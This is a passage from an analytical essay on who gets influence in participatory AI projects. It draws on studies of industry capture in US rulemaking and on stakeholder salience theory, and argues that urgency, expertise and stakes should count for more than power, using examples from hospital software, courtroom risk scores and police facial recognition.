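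The evidence on influence is weaker than the evidence on access. Nobody recorded what the EPA intended before industry first contacted it, so we can't tell what the early contacts changed. Wagner and colleagues assumed that every weakening change came from industry, and the law students who classified the changes often disagreed with one another. Rules with more industry comments did have more weakening changes (correlation 0.56), but changes in industry's favour were also more common in rules that drew more comments from public interest groups. Wagner and colleagues plausibly attribute this to industry also commenting more on those rules, but it shows how little a correlation can establish here. They also note that the EPA may propose stricter rules than it expects to keep, in which case it planned some of the weakening.

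Lobbying continues after an agency finishes its work on an important rule, because the White House budget office then reviews it. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 reviewed rules and found that a rule was more likely to change when only business groups lobbied the office. They found no such effect for public interest groups.

#### Comments that agencies cite but don't follow

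An agency's citing a comment is weak evidence that the comment had any effect. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it did not change the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies building a record that would stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

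*When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center study of rules with large economic effects, reports a similar pattern. Agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised, more often when commenters asked for clearer wording than when they asked for a different policy. Comments on a rule's legal basis got the most detailed replies but rarely changed the policy.

Love's finding counts against the idea that business gets whatever it asks for. It also means that a long, courteous reply to a patients' group may be worth very little.

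#### Tracing single obligations

A rule can contain hundreds of separate obligations, and a commenter may care about only one. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, therefore used a language model to help match 70,075 comments on 36 EPA rulemakings to the obligations they addressed. They extracted 12,243 obligations from the 29 proposals where this was possible. Commenters had addressed only 684 of these.

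The EPA revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Opposition to an obligation didn't make a revision more likely than support did. Most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had addressed, so something else must have prompted many of them, such as internal review, the White House or the threat of a lawsuit.

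Fan and Yao conclude that the inequality lies mainly in who can find the clause that matters, understand it and object in time. They say their data do not settle the question of capture by organisations. More than half of all comments to the EPA consist only of an attached file, which is how many organisations submit theirs, but Fan and Yao recovered the text of just 1,634 attachments. Trade associations may therefore have commented, in attachments that were not recovered, on some of the obligations that seemed to attract no comment.

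Together, the studies provide strong evidence that business has more access to US agencies, and reasonable evidence that it has more influence over rules that get little public attention. They don't establish what the public interest required of each rule, so they don't meet the first step of Carpenter and Moss's standard.

### Information capture and the AI dockets

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who led the air pollution study, has also described information capture, in which well-resourced participants gain control over a decision without bribes or threats, through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit. Officials have to work through all of it, and groups with few staff can't check it, so much of it goes unanswered. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which individuals tended to send mass comments with little new information, while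 organised interests sent enormous comments that seemed designed for "packing the record" before a lawsuit.

Tran and colleagues tested for this in AI policy. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 dockets (the public files on a proposed rule or a request for information) at 10 federal agencies. Every docket had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The researchers dropped 10,452 comments for being shorter than two pages, about 80% of which were written by individuals. They also removed near-identical campaign letters and supplementary attachments, which left 2,664 comments. A language model then extracted every source each comment cited.

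Longer comments cite more, so the researchers estimated how many citations each type of commenter would include at the same length. In simplified form, their model is:

log(expected citations) = a + b + 1.26 × (log(words) − average log(words))

Here a is the value for a business and b is the adjustment for another type of commenter. The model also allows for differences between organisations and between dockets. A business comment of typical length had about four citations. The last column below is that figure multiplied by each group's ratio.

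| Commenter | Citations relative to business (95% interval) | Citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 (1.74–3.32) | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 (1.83–2.95) | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 (1.29–3.59) | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 (1.33–2.08) | 6.7 |
| Business | 1 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 (0.48–0.79) | 2.5 |

The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited at about eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses relied mostly on websites. They were not unusual in citing their own work. The 38 commenters who accounted for 55% of all self-citations included 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses and 9 universities. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

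That conclusion is fair about citations, and it usefully corrects the assumption that companies overwhelm regulators with research. But citations are only one kind of information. A company that describes its own test results or compliance costs may cite nothing, and outsiders find this material the hardest to check. Comparing comments at equal length also leaves out volume, which is half of the definition of information capture. By the model's estimates, a business comment twice as long as a university's would contain about as many citations in total. The researchers also counted trade associations separately from businesses, although many of these associations represent the same companies and cite more than the companies do.

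The study excludes short comments, which makes sense in a study of evidence but removes most of the individuals who took part. Its results therefore describe people and organisations able to write at least two pages. It also excludes supplementary attachments, which are one way to flood a record with material, though only 165 submissions had more than one attachment.

The data exclude private lobbying, and a company with good private access has less need to put its evidence in a public comment. Tran and colleagues also couldn't measure whether any citation changed an official's mind, because many of the dockets never led to a rule.

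Researchers may soon have less material of this kind. In *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) describe broad new limits on public participation in US rulemaking. In *No Further Comment*, Balla and Bunea (2026) add that the European Commission has been using expedited procedures that reduce opportunities to comment.

### What carries over to developers

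The figures from rulemaking don't transfer to participatory AI projects. There is no reason to expect a vendor to have 84 contacts with a hospital for every 0.7 that patients have. The mechanisms probably do, because they depend on time, staff and technical knowledge rather than anything specific to government. Fan and Yao connect their results to warnings about participatory AI that consults people without giving them any power.

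The comparison works best where a public body, such as a hospital, commissions a system from an outside company, because its role is then roughly like the EPA's. It works less well where a company runs a participatory process about its own product, because the company has a commercial interest in the result from the start. An outcome that suits the company may be what it always intended.

Capture would also be harder to detect in a developer-run process. A US agency has to publish its proposal and, as Levin (2025) discusses, respond to comments, and courts can enforce this. Developers usually have no such duty. An agency also makes enough decisions for researchers to look for patterns, whereas a single project may involve a dozen, and the only way to find out what happened is to trace each one. For that, developers would need to keep the following records:

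- A dated statement of whom the process is meant to serve and what result would count as serving them. Without it, nobody can take the first step of Carpenter and Moss's standard.
- The developers' own plan for each open decision, written before any outsider contacts them about it. Wagner and colleagues lacked this baseline for the EPA.
- A log of every contact with vendors, funders and other stakeholders, with the date, the people present and what they asked for. It should include phone calls and informal meetings, and run from before the process opens until after the decision.
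- A list of everyone invited, who declined and who dropped out, together with the financial ties of the participants and of anyone hired to summarise their input.
- Every submission in its original form, including attachments, alongside any summary that the developers relied on.
- Each version of a decision, with a note of what changed, who had asked for the change and why the developers made it. The notes should cover single settings and clauses, because a summary of the whole project would hide them.
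- Requests that the developers refused, and changes that nobody had asked for on the record. A change with no visible source is a reason to check the contact log.
- Changes made after launch and their effects on the people the system was meant to serve. About 70% of the EPA's air pollution rules underwent at least one revision after they were supposedly final.

A small project could keep most of these records in a shared folder. If it can keep only two, the early plan and the contact log are probably the most valuable, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them later. A complete set would let an outsider see that the hospital planned to have doctors check every summary but dropped the check the day after meeting the vendor, and ask the hospital to explain. It wouldn't show a spoken threat that nobody wrote down.

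## Why should urgency and expertise count for more than power?

Records can expose undue influence only after it has occurred. Before then, developers have to decide whose claims come first. Jauhar and colleagues tell them to rank power last among the criteria, but in the theory the criteria come from, power counts as much as the others.

### The theory of stakeholder salience

The definitions of power, legitimacy and urgency draw on a 1997 article by Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood, who wanted to explain why managers attend to some stakeholders and ignore others. They argued that a stakeholder's salience, meaning the priority a manager gives to its claims, depends on how many of the three attributes the manager thinks it has. The table gives their names for the seven possible combinations, with invented examples from the hospital project.

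| Attributes | Name | Priority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Dormant | Low | A funder who takes no interest in the project |
| Legitimacy | Discretionary | Low | A medical charity that offers advice |
| Urgency | Demanding | Low | A student who needs data before a deadline |
| Power and legitimacy | Dominant | Moderate | Senior doctors |
| Power and urgency | Dangerous | Moderate | A vendor threatening to cut off the service this week |
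| Legitimacy and urgency | Dependent | Moderate | Patients at risk from errors in the summaries |
| All three | Definitive | High | A health regulator that has just found a serious error |

Stakeholders can move between rows. Mitchell and colleagues called people with a legitimate and urgent claim "dependent" because they need a powerful ally, or the manager's goodwill, to get anything done. If a newspaper takes up the patients' complaint, they gain some of the newspaper's power and move to the bottom row.

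This theory describes whom managers notice, and those aren't necessarily the people they should heed. A hospital manager may well return a funder's call before answering a patient's letter, but that doesn't make it right. The theory also relies on the manager's view of who has which attribute. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to the networks of companies that supply AI models, data and tools. It uses a definition of legitimacy as a general perception that someone's actions are proper by a society's norms. By that definition, a group that most people look down on can lack legitimacy however good its case is.

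Hopkins and colleagues also point out that power is neither good nor bad in itself. Their own analysis uses urgency and power but leaves out legitimacy, because AI supply chains are too new to have settled norms. This is reasonable for studying who can get a remedy when something goes wrong, but it would be a bad way to choose participants.

Jauhar and colleagues do use the theory to choose participants. They take their fourth criterion, harm, from a 2022 article by Gloria Miller on stakeholders in AI projects. Harm is how badly a system could affect someone's interests, for example through injury, surveillance, or the loss of privacy, money or a job. Unlike power, legitimacy and urgency, which might make a manager listen, harm depends on what the system might do to someone, so it also applies to people who have never heard of the system.

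### The ranking and a discrepancy in it

Jauhar and colleagues give practical reasons for their ranking. Urgency normally comes first because developers who receive information late may no longer be able to act on it. Expertise comes second because non-specialists would need training before they could contribute to the technical middle stage, and that training might not be worthwhile. An urgent claim overrides that default. For example, non-experts may know something important about how the developers turn raw data into features, a step at which many biases enter a system. They should then be able to contribute at that step, even though the "hourglass" usually reserves it for specialists.

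Power itself should earn no priority, so developers have to judge each of a powerful stakeholder's claims separately. Suppose the hospital's vendor discovers that a software update deletes allergies from some summaries. The hospital should hear about this at once, just as it should if a night nurse had found the error. But the discovery gives the vendor no priority in a discussion of whether doctors should check the summaries. For each claim, developers can ask whether someone with the same information but no money would have got the same hearing.

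Jauhar and colleagues describe their criteria as broad reasons that allow exceptions. This flexibility is necessary because a strict order would put a trivial claim with a deadline ahead of an expert's warning about a serious flaw that won't matter for a year.

The paper's body ranks urgency first, expertise second and power third, but its conclusion replaces expertise with legitimacy. The paper doesn't explain the change, which may be unintentional. It treats technical knowledge as a source of legitimacy, so a data scientist ranks the same either way. The ranking changes for people whose legitimacy has another source, such as a minister in an elected government. A minister with no special knowledge or urgent claim has only power if expertise is second, and so ranks last, but ranks ahead of a company that has only its wealth if legitimacy is second.

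Jauhar and colleagues asked when a person's input would be most useful, and expertise is a suitable criterion for that. Developers also have to determine who has the right to make the decision, which is a question of legitimacy. The people with that right are often not the people whose input would be most useful.

Mitchell and colleagues would also dispute ranking urgency first. They compared stakeholders who have only urgency to "mosquitoes buzzing in the ears". *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, 2026) recounts this comparison and gives the example of a researcher with a paper deadline. Part of the disagreement is about what "urgency" means. For Mitchell and colleagues, a claim can be urgent because it matters a great deal to the person making it, so mere insistence may qualify. Most such claims would be excluded if urgency required that delay would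 do harm or lose something irrecoverable, though developers would then have to check that the harm is real.

Some disagreement remains over people whose need is real but whom nobody regards as legitimate, such as prisoners with a complaint about their treatment. The order that Jauhar and colleagues propose seems better here, because developers lose only an hour by listening to a nuisance, while people in a real emergency may lose far more if they are ignored for being unpopular.

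### Why power is a poor guide

The paper gives practical reasons for this ranking, but there is also a more general one. Developers can make a bad decision by misjudging how much it matters to people or by getting the facts wrong. Considering people's urgency helps developers judge how much the decision matters, and considering their expertise helps developers get the facts right, but considering their power helps with neither.

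Urgency shows what people would lose by waiting. Suppose the layout of a hospital's discharge summaries annoys 1,000 patients, and a missing drug warning endangers ten. The hospital can fix the layout next month, but it can't undo an overdose, so it should add the warning first.

Urgency is an incomplete measure of what is at stake, however, because it misses large harms that build up slowly. If the language model gradually made doctors worse at noticing gaps in a patient's record, it might eventually do more damage than an error in the first week, yet this would never be the most urgent problem. Miller's criterion of harm would cover this case. Jauhar and colleagues use harm to identify stakeholders but leave it out when they rank the criteria, and they should probably include it there too.

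Expertise makes a person more likely to be right about their subject. A pharmacist who can spot nine out of ten mistakes in drug names is a better adviser on drug names than a funder who can spot two, and donating more would not make the funder any better at spotting them. Patients know best about other points, such as whether someone who has just had surgery can follow the instructions.

Money, official position, data and the threat to leave help a stakeholder get its way whether or not its claim is urgent or correct. Large companies often have a lot at stake and employ knowledgeable people, so their power might be a sign of both. But once developers have considered a company's stake and knowledge, they learn nothing more about either from its size, so giving it extra priority for being large would count the same things twice.

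The threat to leave can favour those with the least at stake, because it is most credible from people who would lose little by leaving. A vendor can sell its model to another hospital, while a patient with a chronic illness may have nowhere else to go. Developers who give way to whoever can most easily leave will therefore tend to neglect the people who most need the project to go well.

Ranking expertise second and power last makes sense if power means the ability to impose one's will, because a person who accepts a good argument has changed their mind without being imposed on. The ranking would make no sense if power included everything that Hopkins and colleagues list as a source of it, since their list includes expertise and argument alongside force and incentives.

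Brighouse and Fleurbaey make a similar distinction in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010). They accept that some people will have more political influence because they give better reasons, provided that listeners think about those reasons and decide for themselves. They consider unequal influence illegitimate when it comes from threats, bribes, manipulation, or charisma or reputation. By this standard, the vendor's engineer may persuade everyone in the room by showing how often each setting fails, but a hint about next year's price should not affect the decision. Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that they have no practical way to measure illegitimate influences and offset them exactly, so the best one can do is ban or counteract them where possible.

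### Influence in proportion to stakes

The ranking determines when developers should hear from people, but not how much influence each person should have. Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. A person's stake is how much the choice among the available options would affect their life as a whole, not just their finances. Feeling strongly about an issue is not enough to give someone a stake in it. On this view, equal votes in a national election are justified because citizens have roughly equal stakes in the result.

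The related all affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects, and to nobody else. In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) argue that each person's say should also grow with how much the decision affects them. They imagine three people who face three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to one person, who favours it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it.

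To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose each proposal would benefit one person by 10 and cost each of the others 1. With equal influence, all three proposals fail by two to one and nobody gains anything. If influence follows stakes, the person most affected has 10/12 of the influence over each proposal, so all three pass. Each person then gains 10 and loses 2:

10 − 1 − 1 = 8

Everyone ends up better off by 8. Angell and Huseby acknowledge that most real decisions don't work out so neatly, but the example shows that equal influence can leave every participant worse off when their stakes differ a lot.

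Brighouse and Fleurbaey give three reasons for proportionality:

- Equal respect. It is disrespectful to let people who are barely concerned overrule those whose lives a decision would change.
- Autonomy. People have more control over their own lives if they have more say over the things that affect them most.
- Results. With votes weighted by stakes, and everyone voting for their own interests, the winning option is the one that does most for people's interests overall, with extra weight for the worst-off if desired.

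Angell and Huseby address the worry that the rich have more at stake because they own more. They argue that interests not based on property, such as housing or a traditional way of life, also count, and that the rich will often face many people with opposing interests. They also think autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. They concede that some rich people will still have more influence than some poor people.

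Another answer is that a company's stake is the stake of the people behind it. Suppose the vendor would lose £10 million if the hospital dropped its model. If 100,000 shareholders split that loss evenly, each would lose £100, which would change few of their lives. An employee who would lose their job and a patient who might get the wrong medicine each have a much larger stake.

The main difficulty is measuring stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey acknowledge that determining which interests count, and for how much, requires a theory of social justice, and in a participatory project the developers would usually choose that theory. Brighouse and Fleurbaey recommend treating proportionality as a general guideline. Developers can probably tell that patients have more at stake in the accuracy of the summaries than the hospital's press office does, even if they can't say how much more.

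### Elected officials, indispensable partners and experts

Elected officials seem to be an exception to the rule about power. Ajmani and colleagues test this with a deliberately absurd case in which the people of Earth elect an alien to make policy for them. The alien lives light years away, so nothing that happens on Earth can affect it. Even so, most people would probably agree that a properly elected legislator should have a say in whether courts may use a piece of software. Ajmani and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to define stakeholders only as people who use a system or are affected by it, because this ignores legitimacy.

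This is a good objection to the version of the ranking that puts expertise second. It doesn't help the case for power, because the legislator's entitlement to a say comes from the election. A general who seized the same office would have the same power without the entitlement. The entitlement is also weaker where the people most affected could not vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that prisoners keep a stake in political decisions even where the law takes away their vote. And the entitlement covers only the work of the office. A parliament may decide whether courts can use the software, but a politician who phones the developers on behalf of a local company is using power without that entitlement.

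In practice, ignoring powerful stakeholders can make a project fail. If the vendor withdraws its model, the patients get nothing, however fair the process was. Managers therefore have good reason to consider powerful stakeholders, but they should treat a threat as information about which options are feasible. The hospital could first decide what it would choose based on the urgent and expert claims, then ask which options the vendor can block, and record any concession as one made to secure the vendor's cooperation. If it weighs the threat together with the other arguments from the start, nobody can tell afterwards whether it dropped a safeguard because the safeguard was useless or because the vendor disliked it. Concessions may also fail to secure cooperation, as Meta's refusal to sign the EU's Code of Practice showed.

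Threats can also make a claim look urgent when it isn't. If the vendor demands an answer by Friday, it has created the deadline and could remove it. If patients would lose a valuable service on Friday, they have the urgent claim, not the vendor, and they might prefer to lose the service. Sometimes a project depends so heavily on one partner that the developers have to give way. They should then tell the other participants that the question is closed instead of consulting them about it.

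Expertise faces a different objection, which is that knowing more than other people doesn't entitle anyone to rule them. The political philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the belief that it does. A doctor may know better than a patient which treatment is likely to work, but the patient still decides whether to have it.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey take a similar view when they reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Technical knowledge helps someone judge whether a policy will achieve its aim, but it doesn't necessarily help them understand other people's interests or want to advance them. Experts should therefore influence decisions by persuading the people who make them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow that better-informed people might have more power where everyone has the same interests and differs only in knowledge. Deciding whether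 a scan shows cancer is close to such a case, and Jauhar and colleagues suggest that doctors' votes should count for more than ethicists' there.

The ranking withstands this objection if developers use it only to decide whom to hear and when. The objection applies more strongly to the hourglass, because the hourglass leaves experts a stage that includes choices about which kinds of error a system will make. An engineer can estimate how many more sick patients a stricter setting would miss, but engineering can't settle whether a missed illness is worse than ten false alarms. The people with the most at stake should have the larger say in that judgment.

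### A risk-assessment tool in court

One of the paper's examples is software that predicts whether an accused person will commit further crimes. Jauhar and colleagues are mainly concerned with people held in custody before or during trial, known in India as undertrials. US courts have used a commercial tool of this kind called COMPAS. A 2016 analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which Jauhar and colleagues cite, found that COMPAS was much more likely to wrongly label black people as high-risk than white people. COMPAS is proprietary, so outsiders can't see how much weight it gives each factor.

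Jauhar and colleagues identify undertrials, judges, experts in prediction, and officials and politicians as stakeholders. The table shows how their ranking might apply to these groups, the company that sells the tool, and the owner of a private prison, an example from Ajmani and colleagues.

| Stakeholder | Urgent claim | Relevant knowledge | Power | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undertrials and groups that represent them | Strong, since nobody can give back months in jail | Effects of detention, mistakes in police records | Very little | First |
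| Judges | Sometimes | The law, and how they would use a score | High | Second |
| Experts in prediction | Rarely | How accurate the scores are, and for whom | Low | Second |
| The company that sells the tool | Rarely | How the tool works | High | Second on how the tool works, last on everything else |
| Officials and politicians | Rarely | Varies | High | Last, or second if legitimacy replaces expertise |
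| Private prison owner | None | Little | Some | Last |

The prison owner is an awkward case for any definition of stakeholder that includes everyone a system affects, because more high-risk scores could bring the owner more prisoners and revenue. Ajmani and colleagues exclude the owner by counting only people to whom the system has a moral or contractual obligation. The contractual part of this test is weak. They note that the owner is not a client paying for the tool, which suggests that an owner who did pay would qualify. The ranking works better here, since the owner can be on the list and still get no priority.

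People in custody can't easily attend a workshop, so somebody has to speak for them. Jauhar and colleagues suggest civil society groups, and say that officials and politicians may also be legitimate proxies for marginalised people. For people who can't represent themselves, Brighouse and Fleurbaey recommend the trustee most likely to take correct account of their interests. By that standard, a legal aid group would usually be better than the ministry that runs the jails.

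Suppose the developers plan to use past arrests as a feature. Under the hourglass, data scientists would make this choice. But the legal aid group may know that police in some districts often arrest people and release them without charge, so an arrest there is weak evidence of a crime. This claim is urgent because any defendant scored before the developers correct the mistake might stay in jail as a result. The developers should therefore hear it before they train the model, and then ask the data scientists how much the arrests distort the scores.

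The developers also have to choose the score above which the tool labels someone high-risk. Suppose a lower cut-off would flag 40 more people who would go on to commit a crime and 120 more who would not. Experts can estimate these numbers, but the numbers don't show whether it is acceptable to detain three harmless people for each dangerous one. The undertrials have a great deal at stake, and so do the people whom a released defendant might harm. Jauhar and colleagues leave this second group off their list, and developers can easily forget them because nobody knows in advance who they will be. A parliament has the authority to settle such a question in public, which is a good reason to include legitimacy in the ranking alongside expertise.

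The ranking gives no guidance when two urgent claims conflict. Ajmani and colleagues suggest giving priority to people from marginalised groups, an idea they take from critical race theory, which studies how institutions sustain racial inequality. This rule clearly favours a previously convicted person from a racial minority over a prison owner. It helps much less in choosing between a person awaiting trial and a possible victim who live on the same street.

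## How can developers check claims of urgency and expertise?

Ranking urgency and expertise ahead of power does little good if powerful stakeholders can easily obtain both. A vendor can create urgency by putting an expiry date on its offer, or gain expertise by paying a professor to speak for it. Jauhar and colleagues doubt that their ranking will hold in practice, and they don't suggest how developers could tell a real claim from a manufactured one. Developers need tests they can apply equally to a patient, a police force and a multinational.

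### Testing urgency

The United Nations has a rule for businesses that can't deal with every harm to human rights at once. According to Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 24*, a web page that reproduces the rule, they should start with the harms that are most severe or that nobody could remedy after a delay. For an AI project, this suggests three questions:

- What would people lose if the developers waited, and by what date?
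- Could anyone repair the loss later, or compensate for it?
- Who would bear it?

A company that would only miss its launch date does badly on all three criteria, because it can launch a month later and its shareholders can absorb the cost. Jauhar and colleagues would also count a claim as urgent if it is "relationship-sensitive". That seems too generous, because it could include a funder who simply dislikes waiting.

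How much proof developers need depends on what the claimant wants them to do. Suppose a nurse reports that the hospital's language model leaves allergies out of discharge summaries. Pausing the model for a day would cost £2,000 in overtime, and the hospital values the harm from a missed allergy at £100,000. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of such a harm that day is above 2%:

2,000 / 100,000 = 0.02

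The hospital should therefore pause the model first and investigate afterwards. If a vendor wants a five-year contract signed by tonight, the hospital should investigate before signing, because it couldn't reverse that decision if the vendor's reasons turned out to be false.

If urgency isn't defined, it can be used to justify almost anything. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) deals with complaints about three sets of legislative proposals, on corporate sustainability, migrant smuggling and farming. The Commission had skipped the impact assessments and public consultations its rules normally require, saying the proposals were urgent. Its reasons ranged from street protests to its leaders' changing political priorities. In the sustainability case, it gave its departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend,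 to comment on the text. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found that under such a broad interpretation, any situation could count as urgent if the Commission's leaders decided it was.

The Ombudsman recommended that the Commission define urgency and record who asked for each exemption, on what grounds, and who granted it. In April 2026 the Commission listed four considerations: shocks or crises, the consequences of not acting immediately, legal deadlines, and a "political context creating a need for urgent action". The last is circular because it defines urgency by the need for urgent action. The complainants, all civil society organisations, wanted to restrict urgency to well-defined situations such as natural disasters and public health emergencies. They also objected that the commissioner who grants exemptions might also be in charge of the proposal that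 needs one. When the Ombudsman closed the cases in June 2026, she still considered the Commission's plans too unclear.

The complainants' definition of urgency would be too narrow for most AI projects, because it would exclude problems like missing allergies, which are not natural disasters. But a hospital could easily keep the record that the Ombudsman recommended and have someone outside the project team approve any shortcut. These checks matter because the developers themselves may be claiming urgency, especially when their launch date is close.

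### Testing expertise

An expert's knowledge has to bear on the decision at hand, and this can fail in ways that are easy to overlook. A facial recognition company might truthfully report that its software confuses two different people only once in 10,000 comparisons. That is reassuring at an airport gate, where the software compares each passenger with one stored photograph. Parthasarathy and colleagues call this use verification and distinguish it from identification, in which the software compares one face with a whole database. If the police search 100,000 photographs for a suspect, the same error rate gives about ten false matches per search:

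100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10

Developers should also ask for evidence that somebody else can check. Companies often reply that their methods are confidential, and Jauhar and colleagues warn that detailed explanations of a model can help attackers manipulate or copy it. Because of this risk, a company may reasonably decline to publish its evidence, but it should still show it to a vetted outside tester.

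Experts should declare who pays them and what they would gain from each possible decision. Developers can use these declarations to decide which claims to check most carefully. A declared interest doesn't prove an expert wrong, because companies can fund sympathetic experts who sincerely believe what they say. Who paid for a test hardly matters if an outsider can rerun it and get the same result. The expert's interests matter much more when the advice rests on personal judgement, such as whether a rival product will be ready next year.

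These demands could favour wealthy participants, who can afford to commission studies. Developers should therefore expect only the evidence a claimant could reasonably have. If a patient suspects that the summaries are worse for people who speak little English, the hospital should check this itself, because it has the records.

### Lived experience as expertise

Some expertise comes from living with the consequences of a decision. Jauhar and colleagues mention *machizukuri*, a Japanese approach to town planning that treats residents as experts on their own communities. The same idea applies to AI. A hospital's data scientists might use missed appointments to predict which patients will neglect their treatment. Patients from one estate may know that people there miss appointments because the bus is unreliable, which the data scientists would be unlikely to learn from the records.

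A person's lived experience is often decisive evidence of what happened to them and whether they can use a system. One patient who couldn't understand a discharge summary disproves the claim that every patient can. Lived experience is much weaker evidence of how common a problem is or what caused it. Jauhar and colleagues give the example of black mortgage applicants who explain in detail why a lender's software treated them unfairly. An applicant may well know that the software overlooked a debt they had repaid, but they would need to compare many decisions to know whether it rejected white applicants with the same record.

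Developers should also check claims of lived experience, but gently. They can ask several people in the same position separately, and find out who chose and paid the speakers, since a vendor can bring its happiest customers. They should also ask representatives how they know what they report. According to Jauhar and colleagues, the few civil society participants in Indian consultations on AI governance have mostly been legal researchers and technology academics. These participants may understand the law on wrongful arrest very well, but probably few have been jailed because of a false match.

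### The hourglass and its weak middle

Who counts as an expert matters most in the middle of a project, which the "hourglass" model reserves for specialists. The model was originally developed for constitutions. In *The Optimal Design of a Constitution-making Process*, Elster (2008) recommends wide public deliberation before a constituent assembly meets, then more deliberation and a referendum after it produces a proposal. Elster argues that the assembly should be small enough for a genuine exchange of views but large enough to prevent bargaining. Its members should be elected by a method that provides a variety of preferences and information, and they should concentrate on issues where their own interests matter little.

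An AI project rarely meets those last two conditions. Employers choose the engineers who work on the middle stage and usually have a financial interest in the result. Jauhar and colleagues warn against pushing the analogy too far. They defend the closed middle stage on grounds of cost, since non-specialists would need training and many public agencies couldn't run a participatory process at every stage. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't ensure that the specialists will be impartial. The support they cite from AI projects is also thin, with one respondent in a study of the Finnish public sector favouring participation at the beginning and the end.

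Research on constitutions gives some reason to doubt the model even in its original setting. In *When Talk Trumps Text*, Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi (2015) studied 138 constitutions adopted between 1974 and 2011 and rated public participation in the drafting, debate and ratification of each. On a democracy scale from −10 to +10, countries averaged −3.2 where leaders kept control throughout and +5.3 where the public participated extensively in all three stages. Participation in drafting was more strongly linked to later democracy than participation in debate or ratification.

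This contradicts Elster's view that a final vote matters more than public input into the draft. It is weaker evidence against closing the middle of the process to the public, because the researchers' drafting stage includes choosing the people who write the text, which Elster wanted voters to do. Countries that were already becoming more democratic may also have been more willing to involve the public, although Eisenstadt and colleagues used statistical tests to address this. A participatory process that strengthens a democracy also won't necessarily produce accurate software.

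The main objection to using the hourglass in AI is that bias enters during technical work. Some participants at a consultation on a draft of Jauhar and colleagues' paper argued that everyone concerned might be needed at every stage. Developers who decide in advance which stage a person can contribute to will sometimes be wrong. Jauhar and colleagues answer that the hourglass is only guidance, and their exception for urgent claims about features covers some of these cases.

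The exception is right, but outsiders can use it only if they know what developers are doing. Patients can't object to the use of missed appointments as an input if nobody tells them about it. Developers should therefore publish a plain-language list of proposed inputs before they train the model, and leave enough time for replies. This would cost far less than teaching patients to build models. It would also reduce the danger Eisenstadt and colleagues point out, that expertise becomes "a back door for exclusion".

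### Facial recognition in policing

The companion paper on facial recognition shows how a company can re-enter a decision as an expert. Parthasarathy and colleagues assign these attributes to the groups involved in police use of the technology in India.

| Stakeholder | Attributes | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Police, and lawmakers who set limits on them | Power, legitimacy | They decide how to use the technology on the public |
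| Civil society | Legitimacy, harm | It has a constitutional right to criticise policy, and the policy affects it directly |
| Facial recognition companies | Power | They supply the technology |
| Undertrials | Legitimacy, urgency, harm | They can dispute a match, are already facing trial, and could lose their case because of an error |
| Judges | Power, legitimacy | They decide whether a match is valid, under authority from the constitution |

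On these ratings, undertrials should come first and the companies last. But civil society, the police and the company choose the training data together, and the company has primary charge of the "class distribution", meaning how many images the data contain from each group of people. Only knowledge could justify that leading role, yet the company gets no credit for knowledge in the table. Undertrials have no direct part in choosing the data, though a civil society organisation might speak for them.

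Class distribution matters because software tends to make more mistakes with kinds of faces it has seldom seen in training. Someone also has to decide which groups to count. Parthasarathy and colleagues criticise UTKFace, a public dataset of faces from 2017, for having only five labels: White, Black, Asian, Indian and Others. A company could balance its data perfectly across those labels and still include hardly any faces from some regions of India.

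The company's claim to expertise therefore passes the test of relevance only in part. It knows how many images it has and how it trained the software, but it has no special knowledge of which differences matter in Delhi. Overall accuracy figures would not reveal the problem. If the software is right 99% of the time for a group that makes up 90% of the population, and 89% of the time for the remaining 10%, its overall accuracy is still 98%:

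0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 89% = 98%

People in the smaller group face 11 times as many errors.

The company's claim had weaker support from checkable evidence. Writing in 2024, Parthasarathy and colleagues found no Indian standards for certifying the technology's quality and no audit reports on what police forces had bought. They also cite research in which accuracy outside controlled conditions ranged from 36% to 87%, depending on where the cameras were, so good laboratory results may be a poor guide to accuracy on a busy street. The company has a financial interest in the answer, since it sells the software and would have to pay for extra images.

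Parthasarathy and colleagues want the company to explain its constraints to the police and civil society, so that all three can make an informed decision. They also suggest that civil society's views might count for more than the company's on surveillance and privacy. But the police and civil society would still depend on the company's own account of its data. It would be safer for the company to disclose the make-up of the data to an independent tester, who would measure errors on images from the force's own cameras. Groups that represent undertrials could help choose which errors to report separately, because they are likely to know whom the police stop most often.

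The urgency of one use of a system doesn't justify other uses. Delhi's system was originally for finding missing children, and the police later used it for general policing. The search for a missing child easily passes all three tests of urgency, but using the system on suspects was a new decision that put different people at risk, so it needed its own justification.

### Whether talk of existential risk is a smokescreen

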